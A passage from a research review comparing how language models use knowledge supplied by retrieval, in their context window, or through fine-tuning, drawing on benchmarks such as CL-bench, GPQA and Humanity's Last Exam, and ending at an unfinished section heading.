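Retrieval closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one on MMLU Pro, about a third on MATH, and only 7% on GPQA physics. The large model is Llama 3.3 and the small one is Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. Still, we'd expect this pattern if a datastore could replace much of a larger model's knowledge but little of its ability to do long derivations.

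Retrieval raised the small model's score on MATH, even though competition problems hardly test obscure facts. When Lyu and colleagues searched only mathematical text, the model scored 52.7%. With two different copies of Wikipedia, it scored 46.1% and 48.4%, close to its score without retrieval. Mathematical text contains theorems, proofs and solved problems, and the model was probably following methods it found there, which is closer to reading a skill file than to looking up a date.

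Some of the gain could also come from copying. Fang and colleagues found 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions and 14.1% of the MMLU questions in the public datasets. After they removed documents that shared long runs of words with the questions, the MMLU gain hardly changed, and the MATH-500 gain shrank but remained substantial. Such a filter doesn't catch reworded problems.

Retrieval can still help larger models. With retrieval, QwQ 32B, a model trained for long reasoning, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and from 91.0% to 93.2% on MATH-500. The 70B model did worse with retrieval in all three GPQA subjects, but the test has only 448 questions, so a few answers could account for drops of this size.

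### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The newest models have little room left to improve on these tests. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, is harder, and developers sometimes report scores on it both with and without tools.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% of the exam's questions correctly without tools and 64.7% with them. The gain equals about 18% of the questions that the model had missed without tools. Besides searching the web, the model could run code, and the harness repeatedly condensed its context so that it could work through as many as 3 million tokens on a question. We therefore can't tell how much of the 7.9-point gain came from information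 on the web and how much from calculation or longer work. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sources.

OpenAI lists only scores with tools, which are 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot reports 70.0% with tools for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Without matching no-tools scores, these numbers don't measure how much the tools added. Access to tools doesn't make models equal, since Mythos Preview scored about as well without tools as GPT-6 Astra did with them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

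### Where retrieval fails

Sometimes the datastore doesn't contain the answer, even when its source does. More than 70% of the answers to SimpleQA are on Wikipedia, but Fang and colleagues found that common copies of Wikipedia often lack its tables, bullet points and information boxes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4% with one such copy from 2023. The same model scored 69.0% with a June 2025 copy that the researchers extracted more carefully, and 85.2% when they also added the other web pages that the question writers had cited.

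The search can also miss a passage that is in the datastore. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on any search that represents each passage by a single vector. Take n passages, and suppose that for every possible set of k passages there should be some question that returns exactly that set. All vectors have length 1 and d entries, and each relevant passage must outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. Then

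d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. For example, 100 passages form 4,950 pairs. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives 8.5 / 2.4, or about 3.5, so the vectors need at least four entries.

The proof uses a limit on how many question vectors can fit in the space. If two questions must return different sets, their vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls fit. For a million passages, the vectors need only 52 entries if each question has ten relevant passages, but 3,296 if each has a thousand. Web-scale search generally uses vectors with fewer than a thousand entries.

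This limit matters only if people ask for very many different combinations, so Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of people and questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct matches. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results. A keyword search came close to a perfect score, but in a smaller version of the test, the keyword search's score fell by almost 90% when they replaced the items in the descriptions with synonyms.

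That smaller version has 46 descriptions, and the best encoder's top two results still included fewer than 60% of the correct ones. The theorem can't explain this failure, because vectors with 12 entries were enough when Weller and colleagues fitted them directly to the answers. The encoders must have some other weakness, and training one on similar examples hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, matched all 1,000 questions correctly in a single pass with the 46 descriptions in its context. When a datastore is small enough to fit into the context, it may be better to skip the search.

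Other questions need several passages that aren't linked to each other. A request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand combines two separate lists, and a passage from either list may resemble the question only slightly. An agent can get around this weakness of a single search by searching again after reading its first results, if the model can plan a series of searches. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has questions with five or more conditions each, and OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5.

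Repeated searching seems to add less on exam questions. Lyu and colleagues compared their single search with Search-o1, which lets the model issue new queries while it reasons. With QwQ 32B, Search-o1 scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, and the single search scored 63.1%.

A model may also fail to use the right passage after receiving it. To estimate how much accuracy their system was losing, Lyu and colleagues took 100 retrieved passages per question and kept the three that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With these, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% on MMLU Pro, ten points more than with ordinary retrieval and more than the 70B model scored without retrieval. A real system can't select passages this way because it would need to know the answer, and the method may favour passages that merely nudge the model towards the right option. But the result suggests that useful text was often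 among the 100 passages and that the system either ranked it too low or couldn't pick it out from the rest.

Fang and colleagues found signs that models tend to ignore retrieved passages rather than be misled by them. Adding retrieval to a model with 6.4 billion weights changed its answers to 28.1% of MMLU questions, while switching to a model about twice the size changed 39.7%. So for Tarn's reversible programs, even if the search finds the right page of the manual, the model might still write the program in the ordinary way.

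### Missing knowledge or poor access to it?

The puzzling result from kNN-LM, that a model benefits from retrieving text it has already trained on, also holds for much larger models. Fang and colleagues trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights, on public datasets and then let each model search the same datasets. They expressed the benefit as a compute multiplier. To calculate it, they fitted a curve relating MMLU scores without retrieval to training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match the score with retrieval.

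The largest model improved from 76.3% to 81.9%, a gain that would have needed 2.88 times as much training computation, according to the curve. Davidson and colleagues express the benefit of other enhancements in a similar way. From the smallest model to the largest, the multipliers were 5.28, 7.17, 4.74, 4.23 and 2.88, an average of 4.86. The last figure is the least certain because it relies on extending the curve beyond any model that Fang and colleagues trained. Even so, the benefit seems to shrink as models grow.

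The full datasets contained some text that the smaller models hadn't seen. To check whether this mattered, Fang and colleagues let the smallest model search only its own training text. It scored 58.6% on MMLU, compared with 48.7% without retrieval and 60.6% with the full datasets. So more than four fifths of the gain came from text the model had already been trained on.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, using models of 30 million to 3 billion weights. They trained each model on part of a collection of web text and gave it a datastore made either from that part or from text they had held back. For models with 728 million weights or more, a datastore of text the model had already seen in training provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of one made from new text. The advantage of new text was greatest for models with little training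 and mostly approached zero as training increased.

A model can train on a sentence without storing its content. Fang and colleagues used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, far more than a weight can hold, so training must have discarded much of the text. If it discarded a fact, the datastore supplies knowledge the model lacks, rather than helping it reach knowledge it already has. This is probably the main reason for the large gain on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.1 8B could answer almost none of the questions without retrieval.

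Models can also fail to access facts they have stored. The small transformer that Vasudeva and colleagues trained, for example, couldn't produce some stored facts when the prompt was worded differently from its training text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's own internal vectors recovers 55% of kNN-LM's improvement without retrieval. That part of the improvement must have come from better use of what the network had already computed, rather than from the datastore.

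Retrieved text might also help just by giving the model more to process. Fang and colleagues raise this possibility because the average multiplier was 6.16 for science and mathematics but only 2.52 for the humanities, the reverse of what they would expect if retrieval mainly improved recall. To separate these explanations, researchers could reword each question many times without retrieval and check whether the model ever produces the fact. They could also add irrelevant passages of the same length as the retrieved ones. Until someone runs these tests, the multiplier shows that training extracts less from a dataset than it contains, but not whether the rest is missing from the weights or just hard to reach.

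If a developer can either train on a text or leave it in a datastore, Singh and colleagues offer a formula for the trade-off. They write the error on a benchmark as

L = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, R the number of tokens in the datastore, and P the error without retrieval. (N and R are in billions and D/N in tens, and the other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark.) Because of the logarithm, each further doubling of a large datastore adds about the same small benefit. In the experiments, a datastore with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed, and making it up to 20 times larger added little. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per weight, adding a token to the datastore typically saved more than one token of further training.

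The error L in this formula depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. By that measure, smaller and less trained models gained more from retrieval on seven of the nine benchmarks, all except the reasoning tests CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. When Singh and colleagues instead counted how often a model chose the correct option, larger and better trained models generally gained more. A passage on the right topic probably makes several options more likely at once, and a better model is needed to tell them apart. Better queries raised scores on knowledge-heavy tests but made little difference on the others. A successor model may therefore gain more correct answers from the same datastore, even though it needs fewer of the stored facts.

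## How well do models apply knowledge that appears only in the context?

A retrieval system can fail to find the information a model needs. So to test only how well a model uses information, researchers put everything the task requires into the context and choose knowledge the model can't have learned in training. The Tarn manual would suit such a test.

### A language from one grammar book

An early test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely short runs of letters match those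 in a reference translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

Gemini's result seemed to contradict Petrov and colleagues' prediction that models would fail at this kind of task. The model also seemed to have learned a grammar by reading explanations of it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested this by separating the book's example sentences and their English translations from its explanations. Almost all the improvement came from the translated examples. Tests with Nepali and Guarani gave similar results.

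So the models were probably reusing words and patterns from the translated sentences, and hundreds of pages of explanation added little. If programming works the same way, Tarn's sample programs would help a model more than the manual's chapter on how reversible code works. But translation may be a special case, because a translator can build a new sentence from pieces of old ones.

### CL-bench

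Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tested a much wider range of knowledge. Their benchmark, CL-bench, came out in February and contains 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. The input for a task averages 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000, so it fits easily into a current context window. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

To exclude anything a model might already know, the experts invented material, altered real material, or used material from obscure or very recent sources. As a check, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them.

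The contexts fall into four categories. In domain knowledge reasoning, the model might decide a case using the laws and precedents of an invented country. In rule system application, it works with a formal system, such as the rules of a new game or the syntax of a new programming language. In procedural task execution, it has to follow a product manual or a workflow. In empirical discovery and simulation, it has to work out the law behind a set of measurements or a simulated environment.

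The experts also wrote 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no requirements such as giving a certain figure. A task has 16.6 of them on average, and a model solves it only if the answer meets every one. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements would meet them all about 19% of the time (0.9^16). GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and people who checked 100 of its gradings found more than 90% accurate.

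GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, GPT-5.2 18.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 15.8% and DeepSeek V3.2 13.2%. The average for all ten models was 17.2%. GPT-5.1 still solved 21.2% with low reasoning effort, so more inference compute helped only a little. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how an expert with the same documents would do.

Scores on empirical discovery and simulation averaged only 11.8%, about six points below the other categories. Deriving a rule from data is evidently harder for models than applying one stated in the context. Examples helped more than rules in the Kalamang result, but a model can copy parts of an example sentence into a translation, whereas no row in a table of measurements contains the law that produced it.

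The form of the knowledge also matters within a single field. Every model scored above 29% on tasks that require finding and applying the right provision in a set of regulations. The models did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires identifying the parties and weighing evidence. One model scored more than 25 points lower on these tasks.

### Mostly right answers that still fail

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping types. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failed answers, misused the context in 61.5% and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%. Weaker models tended to ignore relevant context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failed answers, but every model misused the context in at least 60%. Stronger models therefore seem to ignore less of the relevant context, but they don't seem much better at applying it correctly.

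One of the tasks closely resembles writing a program with Tarn. The context is the manual for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that skips the safety checks. No such function exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and offered a safer program, but the program left out the airspace clearance request that the manual requires and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

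Partial successes like this are common. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, and in about three quarters of these, the missed requirement was a local rule about how to answer rather than a fact. For example, a context about monitoring a stream of events might require a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the label fails the task.

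Of these local rules, 95.5% can be traced to the context, but only 23.3% can be guessed from the user's question. A rule about warning labels, for example, may share hardly any words with the question, so a search can easily miss it. This helps explain why better searching helped so little. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching or reorganising the context and for checking answers, and none raised GPT-5.1's score by more than one point.

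### Rewriting the context as rules or skills

Zhong and colleagues then asked each model to list the rules in the context before answering. With this list, GPT-5.1 solved 26.1% of the tasks. When it also checked its draft against the list and repaired any violations, it solved 28.1%. The full procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3% and that of Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, from 14.1% to 19.4%.

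The extra computation can't explain these gains, because a general critique with the same amount of computation left the score where it started. Rule lists from the wrong tasks lowered the score below that. The models' own lists covered 94.4% of the graders' requirements about local rules, so the models could find the rules when told to look for them. Their failure to apply the rules was therefore largely a problem of elicitation. However, the prompt included sample lists from other context-learning tasks, which may have shown the model what kinds of requirements CL-bench's experts tend to write.

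*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Ctx2Skill, a method that turns each context into a short skill file without human help or changes to the model's weights. One copy of the model reads the context and writes five tasks with rubrics. A second copy attempts them using the context and the current skill file, and GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Other copies work out what knowledge the failed answers lacked and revise the skill file. The copy that writes the tasks has its own skill file, which the system revises after successes to make the next tasks harder.

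After five rounds, the tasks tend to become extreme and the skill file too specialised. With GPT-4.1, skill files from the first round gave a score of 15.9% on CL-bench, and those from the fifth gave 14.7%. Si and colleagues therefore save a hard failed task and an easy solved one from each round, test every version of the skill file on them, and keep the version with the highest value of

(h + 1)/(H + 1) × (e + 1)/(E + 1)

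where h and e are the numbers of hard and easy tasks solved, out of H and E. With five of each, a file that solves three hard and three easy tasks gets 4/6 × 4/6 = 0.44, while one that solves all five hard tasks but only one easy task gets 1 × 2/6 = 0.33. Adding the two fractions would rate both files equally. Choosing files by this formula raised GPT-4.1's score to 16.5%.

| Model | Context alone | With a skill file written in one pass | With Ctx2Skill |
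|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

GPT-4.1 with these skill files did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro without them. GPT-5.1's grading during the self-made exercises may have helped GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.1 gained almost as much from its own grading.

Si and colleagues also swapped the skill files between models. GPT-5.1 scored 25.8% with its own files and 23.1% with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored 16.5% with its own files and 16.1% with GPT-5.1's. The stronger model's files did not help GPT-4.1, which suggests that it was limited by its ability to apply them.

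### Long and messy contexts

Accuracy on CL-bench falls as the context gets longer. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with less than 4,000 tokens of context but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, at 16.2%. Greater reasoning effort also made more difference with the longest contexts than with short ones.

A second benchmark from Tencent and Fudan, *CL-bench Life* (2026), doesn't show the same decline. It has 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs, with contexts up to 170,800 tokens long. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 19.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 17.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.9%. Without reasoning, several models did worse on longer contexts. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best on contexts over 32,000 tokens, where it solved 23.1% of tasks.

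Neither result isolates the effect of context length, because the long and short contexts come from different tasks. In CL-bench Life, all contexts of more than 35,000 tokens come from records of activity, a category that includes game logs. GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the game-log tasks. A cleaner test would add irrelevant text to the same task in stages and measure how much performance falls at each stage.

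The everyday contexts contain plenty of distracting text, such as changes of topic and plans that somebody later cancelled. In group chats, the models' most common mistake was confusing people's roles. For example, one model treated the woman who had created a work channel as the person in charge, although a colleague made the final decisions. The models relied on outdated information less often. Overall, 79.7% of GPT-5.4's failed answers misused the context and 36.0% ignored part of it.

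The newest models have become very good at finding passages in long texts. In "needle" tests, a model must reproduce a particular passage from a long text that contains several similar ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, and 96.3% with up to a million.

Using a passage takes more than finding it. Two other models differed in how well they did each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, scored 69.7% on a four-needle test but solved 8.4% of the tasks in *CL-bench Life*. Tencent's Hy3 preview scored 33.0% on the four-needle test but solved 15.7% of the tasks. Models also scored low on *CLBench-V*, a similar test with images, where the best of six had an overall score of 0.2847. The model that was best at learning new knowledge from the context was not the best at applying new information.

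### Successor models with the same documents

The contexts in CL-bench don't change, so comparing successive models from one developer shows whether models with new weights use the same text better. The table below combines scores from Dou and colleagues, Si and colleagues, and the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). The reasoning settings differ somewhat, but GPT-5.1 graded all the answers.

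| Developer | Oldest model | Next model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | HY 2.0: 17.2% | HY3: 23.5% | Hy4-preview: 27.6% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: 17.6% | Kimi K2.5: 19.2% | Kimi K3: 27.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max: 14.1% | | Qwen3.8-2.4T: 23.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.1% | GPT-5.1: 21.1% | GPT-5.2: 18.2% |

Newer models usually do better than older ones when given the same documents, sometimes by ten points. GPT-5.2 was an exception: it was worse than GPT-5.1 at following long chains of cause and effect, and it often broke rules explicitly stated in the context. A newer model can therefore be worse at using a document even if it does better on other tests.

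There is reason for some caution about the 2026 models' scores. CL-bench has been public since February, so later models may have trained on its contexts, and the test without contexts covered only GPT-5.1. Tencent also competes on its own benchmark. Dou and colleagues finished the tasks after HY 2.0 was released, which rules out a leak to that model but not to its successors. *Hy3 preview*, Tencent's description of the model of the same name, claims solid gains in context learning and says that the company built both benchmarks from its own business scenarios. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page isn't an independent check, because it takes its scores from the public leaderboard.

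The AllSpark Team's training experiment gives better evidence about what caused the improvement. The team collected 3,515 public documents and had a language model change the names and numbers in them, so that remembering the originals wouldn't help. One model had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being given the document, but scored almost zero on the altered version.

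A teacher model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, then answered questions about each altered document, once with the document and once without. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of its requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, and if the difference was at least 40 points. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 9,625 of the teacher's answers, including the written reasoning, which raised the smaller model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training that rewarded the model for each requirement it met raised its score to 24.6%, slightly above the teacher's 23.9%, although the teacher has about 70 times as many weights.

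Part of this gain may have come from training that resembled the test. The documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, and the grader used the benchmark's own instructions. The student also learned from a much larger model's reasoning, and its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, so it may simply have become better at reasoning. But its score on the everyday tasks also rose, from 8.4% to 13.8%. Its score on the factual questions of SimpleQA slipped from 20.9% to 20.4%. The training improved the student's use of documents without giving it more general knowledge.

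A model can still match a successor without any change to its weights. GPT-5.1, released in 2025, scored 28.1% with Zhong and colleagues' rule lists and checks, slightly more than Hy4-preview scored without them. Training seems to do more for small models. The rule lists and checks added 5.3 points to Qwen3.5-27B's score, while training added 10.9 to that of the slightly larger Qwen model. If a successor writes a better Tarn program from the same manual, the facts about Tarn still come from the manual, but much of the successor's ability to apply them comes from its training.

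## When does the same information do more in the weights than in the context?

Tarn's makers could paste the manual into a model's context or fine-tune the model on it. Comparing an old model with its successor can't isolate the effect of this choice, because their training differs in many other ways. Researchers have therefore compared the two methods using the same model and the same data.

### Facts that work in only one direction

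Suppose the manual contains the sentence "open_chart loads a map". A user will usually ask how to load a map rather than what open_chart does, so the model needs the fact in the opposite order. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse facts it had read in its context, and whether it could reverse facts it had been fine-tuned on.

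The experiment used an existing dataset about fictional celebrities, such as the director of an invented film. For one group of celebrities, the training sentences always gave the name first and the description second. In the test, the model received a description and had to give the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%. The model got almost everything right with the whole dataset in its context, but almost everything wrong after fine-tuning, because it then gave higher probabilities to names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question was.

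Other tests used made-up words, so that nothing from the original training could help. In one, the model received 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and then had to pick the correct statement about troff and yomp from six options. Fine-tuning on the pairs brought it above chance, but reading them in context worked much better. The advantage of context was smaller for reversed comparisons between made-up things. Strange words seem to make long contexts harder to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's score from context dropped considerably.

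The largest test used 2,200 short articles containing real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with invented words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds through the wings. Context was still moderately better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, but it hardly helped with categories for which the articles stated only the larger category they belonged to.

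However, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the data in its context than after fine-tuning on it. Lampinen and colleagues also invented a mathematical procedure, similar to taking a derivative, and taught it by example. Putting the examples in context generally worked better when there were few of them. But adding more steadily improved the fine-tuned model and made little difference in context, so fine-tuning may be the better choice for a procedure with many examples available. All these results come from two models in the same family, neither trained for long reasoning.

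### Drawing the inferences before training

A model can combine two facts in its context when it answers a question. A fine-tuned model seems to store facts largely in the form they had in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a language model combine the facts before fine-tuning. It rephrased and reversed each sentence, and it also read the training documents together and wrote out what followed from each one given the others. The researchers added this text to the fine-tuning data.

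Fine-tuning on the larger dataset matched or beat in-context learning on most tests, though the categories with a single known fact remained difficult. Everything in the added sentences followed from the original data, so they made that data easier to use without adding outside information. Tarn's makers could do the same by having a model turn the manual into questions and answers in both directions before training on it.

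So the failure on reversals shows that ordinary fine-tuning on a plain statement often doesn't store the fact in a flexible form, but it doesn't rule out that weights can hold it that way.

### Counting the gain in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a recent preprint, measure both routes in the same unit. They divide the probability that a model gives to the right answer after receiving the data by the probability it gave before, and take the logarithm to base 2. Every doubling of the probability therefore counts as a gain of one bit. They prove that, on average,

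expected gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information about the answer in the model's memory, which is either the key-value cache or the fine-tuned weights. Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form answers take. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from its memory.

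The proof is short. Let p₀ be the probability the model first gave to the answer and p the probability it gives with the memory. Let P be the answer's true overall frequency and P_Z its true probability given what the memory contains. Then

p / p₀ = (P_Z / P) × (P / p₀) ÷ (P_Z / p)

because everything on the right cancels except p and p₀. The average logarithms of the three fractions are the three terms of the law, in order.

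Suppose Tarn's map format has a code, and eight codes are equally likely. A model with no information about Tarn gives each a probability of 0.125. The manual states the right code, which is 3 bits of information because 2³ = 8. If the model has the manual in its context and gives the right code a probability of 0.9, it gains log₂(0.9/0.125) = 2.85 bits and loses the remaining 0.15 bits in decoding. Suppose instead that fine-tuning stored only which four of the eight codes include the right one. The model then divides its probability equally among those four and gains log₂(0.25/0.125) = 1 bit.

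This example involved no prior repair because the model's initial probabilities matched the true frequencies. If the model had spread its probability evenly over sixteen codes, eight of which Tarn never uses, any text that ruled out those eight would have added one bit without revealing the right code. Chlon and Huang use prior repair to explain Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels still help a model.

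The law also limits what fine-tuning can add. If all the data fit into the context window, a transformer's cache keeps all the information, so fine-tuning can beat the context by no more than the context's decoding loss, which is 0.15 bits in the example. Fine-tuning can do much better only if the data overflow the window or the model uses its context badly.

Chlon and Huang demonstrated the effect of overflow with a small transformer they trained to infer linear rules from examples. They let it read only the last 8 or 16 examples and compared this with fine-tuning it on all of them. Fine-tuning did better once there were 128 examples with a window of 8, or 256 with a window of 16. At 1,024 examples, fine-tuning gained 10.7 bits out of a possible 11.5. When all the examples fit into the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse, and context did better by 2.7 to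 7.0 bits.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted new passages of text better after fine-tuning on four passages than with the same four in its context window. The difference was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even though all four fit in the window. Chlon and Huang attribute it to fine-tuning repairing the model's prior, which putting the passages in context failed to do. Current models use context much better, so the gap may be smaller for them.

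The same framework may explain the failed reversals. Training on a text helps a model answer a question to the extent that learning the text and learning the answer would change the weights in the same direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the first training step on the text barely helps with the question. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example.

Calculating these limits requires the true probabilities, which are known for artificial data but not for the questions people ask about a programming library. For cases where they are unknown, Chlon and Huang offer a statistical test that compares the two routes on fresh questions until one is clearly ahead. In 64,000 series of questions for GPT-2, the test picked the better route in 61,948 and the worse one in 4. The law measures only the value of answers to questions about the given data, so we can't infer from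 a gain of 3 bits on map codes whether the model has become better at writing reversible programs.

### Training on invented news

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests adding information through the weights and through the context, using news, the kind of information a released model most often lacks. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, has 41 invented events set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election and several natural disasters. Invented future events, such as a typhoon in 2032, conflict less with what a model already knows than the altered facts that older benchmarks often use. Moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, for example, clashes with what the model has learned about European football.

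Some questions ask for a stated fact, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Others require the model to link an average of about three facts. A third group asks about likely but unstated consequences.

The researchers also developed a training method called Synapse. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, along with practice questions that each have a good and a bad answer. The good answers to questions about the events include the reasoning, and the bad ones are outdated, invented or needlessly evasive. Two fifths of the pairs teach the model to decline questions it can't answer. A smaller model trains on the articles first, then on the answer pairs, and finally on general examples unrelated to the events.

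They compared this with IKE, which retrieves relevant facts and puts them in the model's context without changing its weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B after it received 542 facts.

| Method | Stated facts | Linked facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, 32 facts in context | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| IKE, all 542 facts in context | 92.9 | 53.5 | 29.3 |
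| Synapse | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
| Synapse, plus 10 facts in context | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

Synapse scored 73.7% overall, and IKE with 32 facts scored 64.2%. For this model, Synapse's whole advantage came from questions about consequences. Context did better on questions about stated facts and, when all 542 facts were available, on questions that required linking them.

Training does better on questions about consequences partly because the trained models decline fewer of them. Across the models Zheng and colleagues tested, the context methods declined 44% of these questions. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, a model trained only on the articles got 84% of the consequences right, but it also answered nearly all the questions it should have declined. The full method got 95% right and still declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, so its gain did not come only from answering more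 often.

GPT-4.1's articles also describe consequences, so Synapse gets material that the bare facts lack. But when Zheng and colleagues gave IKE the same generated text, Llama's overall score fell to 53.6%, apparently because the extra text made it harder to retrieve the right passages. Results also depended on how the information was put into the weights. Standard fine-tuning on the same generated material did no better than IKE, and methods that directly edit the weights associated with particular facts scored below 10%.

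Exact numbers were the main weakness of training, accounting for 64% of the cases in which IKE beat Synapse. Adding ten retrieved facts to the context eliminated these errors. A model can copy a wind speed from its context digit by digit, but it can produce the speed from its weights only if training stored the precise value, because other facts about the typhoon help little in reconstructing it. Picking one of 128 equally likely speeds takes 7 bits of information, while predicting whether insurance premiums rise or fall after a typhoon takes at most one, which general knowledge usually supplies.

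### Patterns that appeared only after training

*SIA* reports an experiment on skills rather than facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs of an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrote the agent's harness or trained the model's weights with LoRA. On each of three tasks, the system improved the harness until progress stalled, then started training.

| Task | First harness | Best harness, original weights | With trained weights |
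|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (running time in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing values in gene data (score, at most 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The harness provided most of the gain on criminal charges and gene data. It barely improved the graphics chip program, which ran about twelve times faster after the weights changed.

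After training, the model used techniques it had never produced with the original weights. For the chip program, it learned to keep blocks of data in fast shared memory and to choose suitable block sizes. For the gene data, it added two lines of code that set negative results to zero and rounded the rest. The values are counts, so they can't be negative or fractional, but none of the rewritten harnesses had included this step.

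The paper concludes that weight updates supply an intuition that no prompt or harness can. The gene example doesn't support such a strong claim. Training found an idea that the search over harnesses had missed, but an engineer could have written it in the prompt as "round the results to whole numbers and set negatives to zero." The chip program is better evidence, because it took several techniques working together. Settling the question would require giving the original model written instructions for those techniques and measuring how fast its program runs.

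The results on criminal charges need particular caution because training rewarded the model for its score on the test cases themselves. No run trained the weights under the first harness, so we also don't know how much training alone would have achieved. Each set of trained weights served a single task that a program could score, so the model may have improved at that task without improving at anything else.

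### Cost, window size, forgetting and correction

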